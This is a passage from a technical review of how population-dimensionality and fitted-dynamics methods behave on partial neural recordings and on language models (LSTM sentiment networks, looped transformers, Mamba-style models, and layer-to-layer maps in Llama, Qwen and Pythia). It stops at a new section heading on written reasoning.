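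The paper also simulates two networks with 4,000 excitatory neurons, where there was no limit on how much could be recorded. In one network the neurons formed 50 clusters with many connections inside each, while in the other connections were equally likely everywhere.

| | Clustered network | Non-clustered network |
|---|---|---|
| Shared dimensionality, 80 neurons and 1,200 trials | Above zero | Zero |
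| Shared dimensionality, 500 neurons and 10,000 trials | About 20 | About 99 |
| Shared fraction of variance in the larger sample | About 90% | About 20% |
| Loss of shared variance in the top five modes, from 80 to 500 neurons | 9% | 61% |

Shared dimensionality levelled off at around 100 neurons in the clustered network but was still rising at 500 in the non-clustered one. In the clustered network, 80 neurons were enough to find the leading modes. With 80 neurons from the non-clustered network, factor analysis found no shared modes until there were about 5,000 trials. A small sample can make a network appear to have no shared structure when it has a lot of weak structure spread over many modes.

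The choice of neurons also affected shared dimensionality, which was lower when 50 neurons came from only a few clusters than when one came from each cluster. The shared fraction hardly changed. In *Population activity structure of excitatory and inhibitory neurons*, excitatory neurons in a non-clustered network shared more variance with inhibitory neurons than with one another. Recording only the excitatory neurons would have made some of that variance look private. MLP neurons and attention outputs in a transformer could have a similar relationship.

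Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* that dimensionality in rat cortex grew linearly with the number of recorded neurons, and faster between stimuli than in response to them. Chun and colleagues' approximation predicts linear growth whenever there are far fewer neurons than stimuli or true dimensions, so the growth alone reveals little about the circuit, and the difference between the two conditions is more informative.

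Low dimensionality is also weak evidence of special wiring. Zhao and colleagues calculated the participation ratio for a network with completely random connections, accounting for the short length of real recordings. A reaching movement lasts about a second, and cortical activity has an autocorrelation time of about a tenth of a second. The result was consistent with recordings from monkey motor cortex. But with so few independent samples, the predicted dimensionality was low for many network settings, so the agreement does not show that the cortex is random either. They propose comparing the directions of fluctuation between behaviours, because the result depends more on the network's structure.

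### Unseen units can change the apparent mechanism

Missing units can change more than the number of modes. Suppose ten relay units pass an input along, one step at a time, and an eleventh unit sums their values from the previous step. The input is independent at each step and has variance 1. The system has no feedback, and any input is gone after 11 steps. A regression on all 11 units recovers the full transition matrix, whose eigenvalues are all zero.

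If an analyst records only the eleventh unit, regression instead gives a coefficient of 0.9, because successive sums share nine of their ten inputs. A unit that feeds 90% of its value back to itself would give the same coefficient. Keeping only the first principal component of all 11 units gives a similar result, an eigenvalue of about 0.91, because that component consists mostly of the eleventh unit. Longer lags reveal the difference, since the eleventh unit's values are uncorrelated ten steps apart, while a feedback unit's would still have a correlation of 0.35. Unlike in a feedback unit, raising the eleventh unit's value would also have no effect on its next value.

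Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, demonstrated the same kind of error in larger networks. They built two networks that add up an input over time. The first is a line attractor, which holds the running total by feeding one pattern of activity back to itself. The second is a feedforward chain, which passes activity from one pattern to the next without feedback. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each and fitted a linear dynamical system with five latent dimensions.

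Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had the form of a line attractor. In each, the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. The chain has no such slow pattern. A long chain can retain an input by passing it through many patterns, but a model with five latent dimensions can produce a long memory only by making one pattern decay slowly.

Qian and colleagues also analysed linear networks driven by noise. If the connection matrix is symmetric, so that its patterns do not feed into one another, partial observation cannot make the slowest timescale look longer than it is. With a long enough recording, a model fitted to only part of a line attractor network correctly shows a line attractor. For a chain of neurons, the error grows with the number of unseen neurons. As the chain gets longer and the number of recorded neurons stays fixed, the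 fitted model's largest eigenvalue approaches the value for perfect memory.

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that dynamics reconstructed from very few neurons can differ widely from the true dynamics, depending on which neurons the experimenter happens to record. This holds even if the analyst knows the equations and the weights of the recorded neurons.

Studies of language models often keep only one layer or a few principal components, so their data are partial even though every unit is available. An attention head that averages over the last ten tokens acts much like the eleventh unit. The values it averages come from the layer below, which a table for one layer leaves out. The averaging would make activations persist across tokens, and this persistence would look like feedback.

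It helps to know which connections are possible. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish brain in which one group of neurons depended on input from another. A model with no constraints mostly missed this input and relied instead on recurrence within the receiving group that did not exist. A second model was given a list of the possible connections between the groups, but not their strengths. It recovered the signs of the connections and the pattern of their strengths, and predicted how activity would return to normal after a disturbance. A transformer's architecture already provides such a list.

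### A sampling protocol

The following steps address these problems for a language model.

1. Choose documents at random from a stated source and remove duplicates. To estimate dimensionality, take one token from each document, or a few that are far apart. Fitting dynamics requires consecutive tokens, so count documents when estimating uncertainty. Assign whole documents to fitting or testing before looking at any activations.

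2. Record the same positions in every document, such as tokens 500 to 600, because both dimensionality and the correlations between tokens change along a text. To compare topics, also match the variety of the tokens at those positions. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, goes further and measures how a layer represents a token by inserting it at one fixed position in many different contexts, so that each context contributes a single measurement.

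3. Repeat the analysis with an eighth, a quarter and half of the documents, and then with the same fractions of the units. If a corrected estimate is still rising at the full sample size, report it as a lower bound. Where possible, repeat it on models from several training runs too. In five successful runs of the same small transformer, Oskin found participation ratios between 98 and 107 in the early layers, so a difference of a few percent between two models may mean nothing.

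4. Fit the model separately to two halves of the documents. Compare the subspaces of the shared modes using the angles between them, and compare the eigenvalues of $A$. Modes and timescales that appear in only one half may be accidents of sampling.

5. Run the same analysis on surrogate data, in which one kind of structure is missing. To remove the shared modes, shuffle each unit separately, as in parallel analysis, but across documents at a fixed position. Shuffling the order of tokens within each document keeps the shared modes and removes the dynamics. The surrogate should preserve everything that the analyst does not want to count as a finding. Amin tested whether activations differ between grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentences, grouped by type of error. Against random labels, the result was significant at nearly every layer. Swapping the labels within each pair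 of sentences gave the same result, so it came from the wording of the sentences and had nothing to do with grammar.

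## What do the methods find in language models that are built to be recurrent?

The weights of a recurrent network determine the map from its state at one step to its state at the next, so an analyst can check a map fitted to the activations against the real one. Most studies of these networks analyse the real map directly instead of fitting one, so they mainly show what a good fit should recover.

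### Line attractors in sentiment networks

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. Each network reads one word at a time and updates its hidden state by $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the word's embedding. Their main example, trained on Yelp reviews, is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps. Two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in its hidden states. The hidden states of untrained networks varied along many more dimensions.

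To learn how the network used those few dimensions, they looked for fixed points, which are states that the map leaves unchanged when the input is zero. The search has four steps:

1. Start from a hidden state that the network visited while reading a review.
2. Apply the map once with zero input and measure how far the state moves: $q = \frac1N\lVert h - F(h,0)\rVert^2$, where $N$ is the number of units.
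3. Adjust $h$ by gradient descent to make $q$ smaller, and keep the result if $q$ falls below $10^{-8}$.
4. Repeat from many other starting states.

This gave about 500 points for each architecture. The points are only approximately fixed, since a typical unit at the threshold still moves by 0.0001 per step. Over an average Yelp review of 175 words, that adds up to less than 0.02.

The next stage is linearisation, which replaces the map near a fixed point $h^*$ with its slopes there. If $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$ is a small deviation, then

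$$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + K u_t, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial u_j}.$$

The matrix of slopes $J$ is called the Jacobian. The equation is that of a linear dynamical system without noise, with $J$ in place of $A$. DMD would estimate such a matrix from recorded activations, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated it from the network's equations. They needed recorded activations only to choose starting points for the search.

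The eigenvalues of $J$ show how long a word's effect on the network lasts. A mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks to 37% of its size in $1/|\ln|\lambda||$ steps. The slowest mode took about 1,000 words to shrink this much and the next two took about 100, while most modes decayed much faster. By the end of a 175-word review, the slowest mode would keep about 84% of the first word's effect, and the next two would keep about 17%.

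The fixed points lay along a curve, and the slowest mode at each point was aligned with the curve. This arrangement is called a line attractor. The state returns to the line if pushed off it, but stays at its new position if pushed along it. Words such as "great" pushed the state one way along the line and words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, while neutral words had little effect. The state's position on the line is thus a running total of the evidence, and the network classifies the text based on that position. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into $N$ categories have an attractor with $N-1$ dimensions, which for three categories is a triangle.

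A running total cannot represent "not good", because in the linearised map each word's effect is independent of the other words. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" negates the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor with an eigenvalue very close to 1, along with short-lived modes associated with "extremely" and "not". A single pair of matrices fitted to whole reviews would average over these contexts.

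These networks are classifiers whose task requires them to store little more than one number. Looped transformers are a harder test of the methods because they predict text.

### Recording the state of a looped transformer

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly, and some designs add layers before and after the loop that run only once. To record the state, an analyst keeps the text fixed and saves the residual stream at the same layer on every pass, which gives each token a table with one row per pass. As in an ordinary transformer, a token's full state also includes the vectors of all earlier tokens.

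If $\Phi$ is the map for one pass, a fixed point is a state with $\Phi(h^*) = h^*$. Yang, Han and colleagues call a fixed point stable if every state that starts close enough converges to it (*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, 2026). In an orbit, the state keeps moving around a closed path, while in a drift it keeps moving in roughly the same direction.

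Whether an analyst sees a fixed point or a cycle can depend on how often they record. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues proved in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) that if the whole block reaches a fixed point, every layer inside it reaches one too. Suppose the block has two layers, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and $B_2(B_1(h)) = h$. Applying $B_1$ to both sides shows that the state after the first layer, $B_1(h)$, also returns to itself after a full pass. If the two fixed points differ, recording once per loop shows a constant state, while recording after every layer shows the state alternating between two points. In a version of Llama retrofitted with a six-layer loop, the path through the layers settled into such a cycle.

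### Which models settle

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems. Three settled quickly.

| Model | Loops in training | Original input added at every loop? | Behaviour over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae 770M | 8 | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | No | Drifts |

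They measured the distance from each state to the state after loop 128. This distance must reach zero at loop 128 even if the model is still drifting, so the evidence for settling is how early it falls. Step size is a less reliable measure, because Ouro's steps became small although it never reached a fixed point. For example, if the step at loop $r$ has length $1/r$, it is below 0.01 by loop 128, but the steps between loops 64 and 128 still add up to about 0.7. The angle between successive states can also be small when a model hasn't settled. In one untrained design, the vectors grew without limit, so each new contribution hardly changed their direction.

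Adding the original input at every loop, called input injection, seems to be what makes most of these models stable. For models that do not normalize the residual stream between layers, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

$$h_{r+1} = A h_r + B e + g(h_r, e),$$

where $e$ is the injected input and $g$ contains the nonlinear part of the block. Without injection, $A$ is the identity matrix, so the linear part never shrinks the state. With injection, $A$ comes from learned weights. Its largest eigenvalue had a size between 0.45 and 0.52 in three retrofitted models. The value for Huginn was 0.24, but Huginn normalizes its residual stream, so the equation does not apply to it.

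A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models with $A$ replaced by a single number, using at most 16 loops in training. When the number was 0.25, predictions stayed about equally good as they added more loops, but when it was 1, the residual stream kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops.

A looped model can settle into a stable state and still give a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues trained small looped transformers on four-digit addition and varied where they normalized the activations. Normalizing only the input to each sublayer let the state grow until accuracy collapsed. Normalizing the residual stream kept the state bounded, but it settled into states that gave wrong answers. Adding layers before and after the loop did not fix either problem. On grade-school mathematics, Ouro's performance fell 20.47% from its peak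 after eight loops. Training that penalized the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian reduced the drop to 8.26%.

### What a fitted map would recover

A map fitted to the states of a looped model should be compared with the full Jacobian, which includes the slope of the nonlinear part $g$ as well as the matrix $A$ in the equation above. Even with perfect recordings, the map should not match $A$ alone. If $A$ is 0.48 in some direction and $g$ has a slope of 0.4 there, a small deviation is multiplied by 0.88 in each loop.

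The injected input causes a larger error. It stays constant across loops but differs between tokens, so a regression that pools tokens and leaves it out mistakes it for memory. Suppose each token's state starts at zero and follows

$$h_{r+1} = 0.5\,h_r + 0.5\,e,$$

where $e$ varies between tokens with mean zero. Each state moves halfway to its own fixed point $e$ at every loop. Regressing each state on the previous one over eight loops gives a coefficient of 1.06, which would mean that the state grows. The correct answer is 0.5.

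This error is easy to avoid because $e$ does not change, so subtracting successive states removes it. This leaves $h_{r+1}-h_r = 0.5\,(h_r - h_{r-1})$, and regression on these differences gives a slope of exactly 0.5. In a real model the slopes also vary with the state. If the model settles quickly, only the first few loops are informative. After that, the rows barely change and the differences are mostly rounding error.

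### How common are orbits?

The developers of Huginn reported that some tokens orbit or drift instead of settling. To find out how often this happens, Blayney and colleagues wrote an algorithm that measures the cosine of the angle between a token's state at each loop and its state after the final loop. It classifies the token as settled if the cosine is at least 0.95 for at least 90% of the loops. Otherwise it checks for a regular oscillation, which counts as an orbit, and then for a steady trend, which counts as a drift.

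Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens in the mathematics test set failed to settle. A long prompt describing a thoughtful assistant raised the share to 0.14%, while padding tokens of the same length gave 0.05%, so length alone does not explain the increase. With the assistant prompt, 2.81% of questions had at least one token that failed to settle. In the retrofitted Llama, the share of tokens that failed to settle rounded to zero in every condition.

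Blayney and colleagues warn that these percentages depend heavily on the algorithm's settings, which they chose by looking at example trajectories. Tokens labeled "unknown" often had an orbit at another layer of the loop, which suggests the algorithm misclassified some of them. The threshold also hides small orbits. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to 18 degrees, so a state that keeps circling within 18 degrees of its final position counts as settled. Across settings, large orbits were rare, and the long prompt made them more common.

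### Do oscillations do any work?

An oscillation could be part of the computation or a slowly decaying remnant after the answer has settled. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested this by intervening on two looped networks, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Both solve puzzles such as Sudoku and are not language models, so the results may not apply to text.

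Park and Rusch first found fixed points that gave the correct solution and calculated the Jacobian at each. They kept the cases in which the slowest mode oscillated. In FPRM this mode typically flipped sign at every step. In HRM it spiralled slowly, turning by about 4 degrees per step. Near the fixed point, the mode $u$ and the rest of the state $v$ follow

$$u_{t+1} = S u_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = G v_t + H u_t.$$

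The mode evolves independently of the rest of the state, $v$, but continually affects it through $H$. Suppose $G = 0.5$ and $S = -0.95$. Without the mode, $v$ would shrink to a thousandth of its size in 10 steps. The mode takes 135 steps to shrink that much, and because it drives $v$, $v$ ends up decaying at the same slow rate.

To test this in the real networks, Park and Rusch halved or removed the mode once, near the solution, and then let the network run normally. The rest of the state responded as the Jacobian predicted. Factoring out the mode's contribution reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. FPRM's decoded solution did not change. Near the solution, the oscillation therefore mainly delays settling, although most of the settling time remains without it.

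The oscillation may matter earlier in the computation. In another experiment on FPRM, Park and Rusch halved the alternating part of every update from a chosen point onward. As a control, they removed the same amount of movement along a non-oscillating direction.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating part, before the answer stabilized | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
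| Control direction, before the answer stabilized | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Alternating part, after the answer stabilized | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

Park and Rusch conclude that oscillation can support the earlier reasoning. Their evidence is at most suggestive, because the first two intervals overlap. They also estimated the early direction from recent updates, so that direction may not be the mode that causes the delay near the solution.

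Their own network, QRR, is designed so that its state can rotate in certain directions that do not affect the readout or the rest of the computation. This rotation may continue after the answer is final, so DMD on the raw states could find a persistent oscillating mode that has no effect on the output.

### Does each loop repeat the same operation?

A looped transformer applies the same weights on every pass, but to a different incoming state. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied small looped transformers that had to follow arrows through a graph for eight steps. They trained the models only on the final node, then applied the output layer after every loop to see which node the model would give.

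In a model with eight loops, the answer advanced by one node per loop on some walks and by two on others. In a model with six loops, the answer advanced at irregular speeds. Both models stayed at the final node when run for longer. The plotted walks are selected examples, and an intermediate readout may not show everything in the state, so Wu and colleagues also intervened.

They froze the six-loop model after it reached its answer and inserted a learned linear map before one extra loop. The map acted on each token separately, so it could not follow an arrow by itself. Without the map, the extra loop moved to the next node in 48.2% of cases. One version of the map raised this to 99.6%, and another made the same frozen loop move two nodes ahead in 98.2% of cases. Control weakened with repeated use, and after three uses in a row, the one-node map gave the correct node 56.3% of the time and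 the two-node map 23.6%.

The choice between one and two nodes depended largely on attention patterns, the weights that determine which positions a token reads from. Wu and colleagues copied the second layer's patterns from a two-node run into a one-node run and left the information at each position unchanged. This raised two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying in the other direction raised one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

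Ouro-2.6B showed a similar effect after it was fine-tuned to track a letter passed from person to person. On 256 questions requiring eight transfers, the model got none right without the linear map, 251 with it, and 248 with only the attention patterns from the run with the map.

The loop could perform only operations that training had prepared it for. Models trained on every intermediate node moved one node ahead in 100% of cases with a suitable map, but two nodes ahead in only 13.2%. Models trained on just the final node moved one node ahead in 66.5% of cases and two nodes ahead in 50.5%. Stopping rules can also shape the loops. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) point out that a learned stopping gate usually also sets how much each loop's prediction counts during training.

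A single linear map fitted across all loops would average over these operations. A switching linear dynamical system might assign the one-node and two-node steps to different regimes, even though the network uses the same weights for both.

### State-space language models

State-space language models such as Mamba, and related recurrent models such as RWKV, could provide a more direct test. Their layers carry a memory from token to token, which in simplified form follows

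$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t.$$

The transition matrix $A_t$ is explicit in the model, so an analyst could fit a linear dynamical system to the recorded states and compare the fitted matrix with $A_t$ entry by entry. I have not checked whether anyone has published this comparison for Mamba or RWKV.

One difficulty is that in Mamba and recent versions of RWKV, $A_t$ depends on the current token. Suppose a one-number memory keeps its whole value at 90% of tokens and loses it completely at the other 10%, and that the erasures and new inputs are random. Regressing each value on the previous one gives 0.9, which wrongly implies that the memory fades gradually. Longer lags do not help, because the correlation between values $k$ tokens apart is $0.9^k$, the same as for a constant $A$ of 0.9. Fitting a separate coefficient for the tokens that erase the memory would recover the two true values, 1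 and 0.

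## What do they find across the layers of an ordinary transformer?

Each layer $\ell$ of a transformer adds an update to the residual stream $x_\ell$ it receives, so each activation helps produce the next. A map fitted from one layer to the next can therefore describe a real causal step, although each layer has its own weights. Information that attention heads bring in from earlier tokens acts as an outside input.

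### Paths through Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 short passages of Wikipedia text. They recorded it at the last token of each passage, twice in each of the 32 layers, before the attention heads and before the MLP. This gave 64 rows of 4,096 numbers per passage.

Individual coordinates changed gradually. Across passages, a coordinate's values in successive rows typically had a correlation above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and the correlation rose with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts call this unexpected because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary in theory. But each layer adds its update to the old value, so successive values can be highly correlated along any axis. If the update is independent of the old value and has half its variance, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1.5} \approx 0.82$.

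Activations also grew denser. Most coordinates were close to zero in the lowest layers and moved away from zero with depth, usually keeping their sign. The steps between rows became longer, especially in the last third of the network. A running sum of updates tends to grow even if the updates are unrelated, so the growth is weak evidence of what the layers compute.

Mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. For normally distributed values, the two would rise together. The paper's formula adds up probability densities without multiplying by the area of the grid cells. If the code does the same, larger activations alone would lower the estimate.

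Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change and counted the path's full rotations. The average was 10.74 rotations over the 64 rows, but about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They compare these paths to unstable periodic orbits.

The rotations are not evidence of orbits, because a random walk gives almost the same number. In such a plot, the path moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative, so it tends to circle clockwise whatever the data are. If the steps are independent and normally distributed, and the rate of change is half the difference between the two neighbouring values, the expected turn is about 64 degrees per row, or 11 rotations over 64 rows. The control probably shuffled points that had already been calculated, since a shuffled series would also rotate if its rates of change were recalculated.

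Fernando and Guitchounts also ran PCA on the activations from all layers and laid a grid over the plane of the first two components. They then replaced the model's activation at a chosen layer with a point on the grid and followed its path through the next 12 rows. The path recovered fairly well after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from the original after changes at layer 0 or 31.

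They describe the recovery as "attractor-like", but an attractor is a property of a map that is applied repeatedly, and here every layer is different. Attention could also explain the recovery. The experiment changed one activation and left the earlier tokens intact, so later layers could retrieve the lost information from those tokens. The baseline path also came from a single short prompt. Replacing the activations of all tokens at once would help separate recovery through attention from correction within the token's own stream.

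### One linear map for each topic

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, used dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) to fit linear maps that predict the next layer's state from the current one. They fitted one map of rank 100 for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, using 100 questions per subject and pooling the steps between all layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the average prediction error was 18.4% of the next state's length.

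They convert each error into a share of variance explained, $R^2 = 1 - \text{error}^2$, which averages 0.91 over all layers.

| Step | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Embedding to first layer's output | −0.04 |
| Next step | 0.35 |
| Next step | 0.48 |
| Interior, states 3 to 33 | About 0.99 |
| Final layer | 0.73 |

Six other Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, had a similar interior. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the map across depth is nearly linear except at the two ends.

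They also use the map to give each subject a "fingerprint", the subspace spanned by its 50 strongest modes. For 72% of subjects, the subject with the closest fingerprint belonged to the same broad category, such as humanities, compared with 24% by chance. When they split each subject's questions in half and made a fingerprint from each half, the closest match was the same subject 97% of the time. Computer science, econometrics and computer security were close to machine learning, which Kayal and Dashti tentatively attribute to a shared quantitative computation.

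The fingerprints are reproducible, but they may reflect which directions a topic's activations occupy rather than how the layers transform them. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with the principal components of the activations. That comparison is important because the match with categories was still 72% with all 100 modes, when the subspace no longer depends on how the map divides into modes. Amin already showed in experiments on Pythia that prompts on different topics vary along partly different directions.

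### What a shared map averages

Suppose each layer simply multiplied its input by a matrix $A_\ell$, and let $S_\ell$ be the average of $x_\ell x_\ell^\top$ over the states that enter it. Least squares over all layers then gives

$$\hat A = \left(\sum_\ell A_\ell S_\ell\right)\left(\sum_\ell S_\ell\right)^{-1},$$

provided that the last matrix is invertible. This is a weighted average of the layers' maps, and it can describe an operation that no layer performs. If one layer turns every state by 30 degrees and the next turns it back, and the states spread evenly in all directions, the fitted map multiplies every state by $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$. It implies steady decay without rotation, although both layers rotate and neither shrinks anything.

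Larger states also get more weight. If the states entering a late layer are ten times as long as those entering an early one, the late layer gets 100 times the weight. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the residual stream grows with depth, and that a sufficiently flexible fit recovers this growth as a separate mode. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) avoids averaging across layers by fitting a separate map for each one.

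The real layers differ. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the Jacobian of every layer in three models. They measured the overlap between the directions to which a layer is most sensitive and the directions in which its output changes most. An overlap of 1 means that the directions coincide, and unrelated directions give 0.016. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap rose from about 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29. After they subtracted the identity matrix, which represents passing the state on unchanged, it stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. The high overlap in late layers is therefore largely due to those layers changing the state less.

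About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs. Fernando and Guitchounts take this as a sign that rotation is widespread, but a random matrix of this size would have about 99%, so the figure is limited evidence for that. They also passed each token through the layer on its own, so the Jacobians leave out the effect of attention to other tokens.

In *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged statements under instructions to answer either truthfully or falsely. For each instruction, the researchers calculated the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. The two directions were roughly parallel at first, then became perpendicular, and were nearly opposite in late layers. A linear map applied to each token separately keeps exactly parallel directions parallel, so it could produce this reversal only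 by amplifying small initial differences between them.

Attention is a more natural explanation. Copying the average outputs of a few attention heads from the false-answer runs into the truthful runs reproduced much of the change in both the direction and the answers, while copying randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. A fitted map without an input term would average over the two instructions, even if it described only one layer.

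### Predicting no change

An $R^2$ of 0.99 can be weak evidence for a linear rule, because predicting that the state will not change can score just as high. If a layer's update is a tenth as long as the resulting state, that prediction has an error of 10% and an $R^2$ of $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$. Any claim about dynamics across depth needs to be compared with this baseline.

For five subjects, Kayal and Dashti report an average error of 0.245 when predicting no change and 0.190 with the fitted map. The map's error is about 22% lower, and a rough calculation from these averages suggests that the map accounts for 40% of the squared length of the updates. They do not give the no-change baseline for each layer, so the gain could be concentrated near the ends of the network. In the interior, where they report 0.99, the map may improve very little on predicting no change. They also don't describe testing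 the map on held-out questions.

Their comparison with a nonlinear method does not show whether the layers are linear. The best version of that method had an error of 0.64, far worse than predicting no change, so it failed for reasons unrelated to the network.

In an earlier study, *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) showed how much the baseline matters. They fitted the best linear map between each pair of adjacent layers in several model families and obtained scores of about 0.99, but the scores dropped considerably when they fitted the updates instead of the states. They attribute part of the high scores to the small size of the updates. Kayal and Dashti cite the 0.99 as support for their own result but do not mention the drop.

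A few large coordinates can raise the score further. Suppose one of 2,048 coordinates stays at 1,000 while the others have size 1. A prediction that gets the large coordinate right and sets the others to zero has an $R^2$ of 0.998. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that such extreme values appear only in intermediate layers, where the linear map seems to work best. They mostly occur at the first token, whose activation vector can grow in length by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in early layers, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025). The effect on a score therefore depends on whether the analyst includes that token.

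The score can also be high because the activations vary in few directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that very few principal components explained 90–95% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, and that the number needed rose again in the last layers. Llama did not show this pattern, yet its interior layers also scored about 0.99, so low dimensionality cannot be the whole explanation.

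A better score would measure the error against the variation in the updates:

$$R^2_{\text{step}} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x_{\ell+1} - \hat x_{\ell+1} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert (x_{\ell+1} - x_\ell) - m_\ell \rVert^2}.$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the average update at layer $\ell$. Predicting that every state moves by $m_\ell$ scores zero, and predicting no change scores zero or less. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance before computing the score would stop a few high-variance coordinates from dominating it.

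### An equation of motion for average tokens

In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear and Does Not Descend Its Own Density*, Quemy (2026) scores predictions in essentially this way, using data from Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. To get a path for each word or word piece, Quemy averaged the residual stream over all positions where that word or piece came next. The path for "dog", for example, averages the states at "the" in "he walked the dog" and at "her" in "she fed her dog". This gave 25,268 paths for Pythia-160M. Quemy fitted separate rules to each layer and tested them on held-out paths.

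When the states were reduced to 16 principal components, a quadratic rule scored higher than a linear one at all 12 layers of the smaller model, with a median of 0.83 against 0.69. However, most of this advantage comes from the reduction itself. Suppose all states lie on the curve $y = x^2$ and a layer adds $y$ to $x$. The layer is linear, but an analyst who records only $x$ sees it change by $x^2$. Quemy built an artificial flow that was linear in all 768 dimensions, and the quadratic rule still scored higher at every layer, by 88% of the original margin.

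With all 768 dimensions, about 3% of the step was nonlinear for average paths. For individual states, the median was 17%, with a range of 2% to 25% across layers. Averaging over contexts removes much of the nonlinearity, so the individual states are better evidence that the layers are nonlinear.

Quemy also split the predicted motion into a part that runs downhill on some landscape and a rotating remainder. Rotation accounted for 4–45% of the motion, depending on the layer. An artificial flow with no rotation in the full space still showed 1–23% rotation after the reduction, so some of the measured rotation is also an artefact, but the largest values are too big to explain this way.

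The equation also needs a noise term, which Quemy calls diffusion. The form of this noise mattered as much as the curvature. When only the linear rule could use noise correlated between components, it predicted the steps better than a nonlinear rule at eight of 12 layers. The nonlinear rule predicted them better at all 12 layers when both rules could use correlated noise.

The noise term contains persistent information about the token that the fitted rule leaves out, rather than randomness in the network. Drawing fresh noise at every layer made simulated tokens bunch together, with about half the real spread in the middle of the network. Giving each simulated token the sequence of errors from one real token restored the spread to 93–119% of the real value, except at the final step.

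### Do the linear and nonlinear results conflict?

The two results are compatible because one measures the linear map's error relative to the whole state and the other measures it relative to the update alone. Suppose a layer's update is a tenth as long as the state, and the best linear map misses 17% of the update's squared length. That error is only 0.17% of the state's squared length, so the map scores 0.998 on Kayal and Dashti's measure, but it scores 0.83 on a measure of the update alone.

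Kayal and Dashti fit one map per topic to all layers, while Quemy fits each layer separately and mostly uses averages over contexts. Neither study has shown that a single rule governs the whole network.

| Study | What it measures | Is there a no-change baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025 | Similarity and paths across layers | No |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Linear fit between adjacent layers | Yes, they also fit the updates alone |
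| Kayal and Dashti | Error relative to the whole state | Only for five subjects, averaged over layers |
| Quemy | Variation in the updates | Yes, built into the score |

The small part that a simple map misses can still affect the model's output. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, approximated each layer with simple maps that act on one token at a time, then ran the rest of the model from the approximated state. The rank correlation between the approximation error and the change in the model's predictions was 0.80–0.91 in four Pythia models, but 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Larger disturbances usually have larger effects whatever their direction, so showing whether the missed part is especially important would require a comparison with random disturbances of the same size.

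## What do they find across tokens and reasoning steps?

An activation in a language model cannot directly affect the same layer at a later position, but it can change which words the model writes, and those words become part of the input for everything that follows. When the model writes out its reasoning, a rule fitted to how activations change from one sentence to the next could therefore describe the model's computation or just the way its text is organised. Neighbouring sentences share a topic, opening sentences differ from closing ones, and some projections make any sequence look smooth, so a fitted rule has to capture more structure than these effects would produce.

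### A switching model of written reasoning

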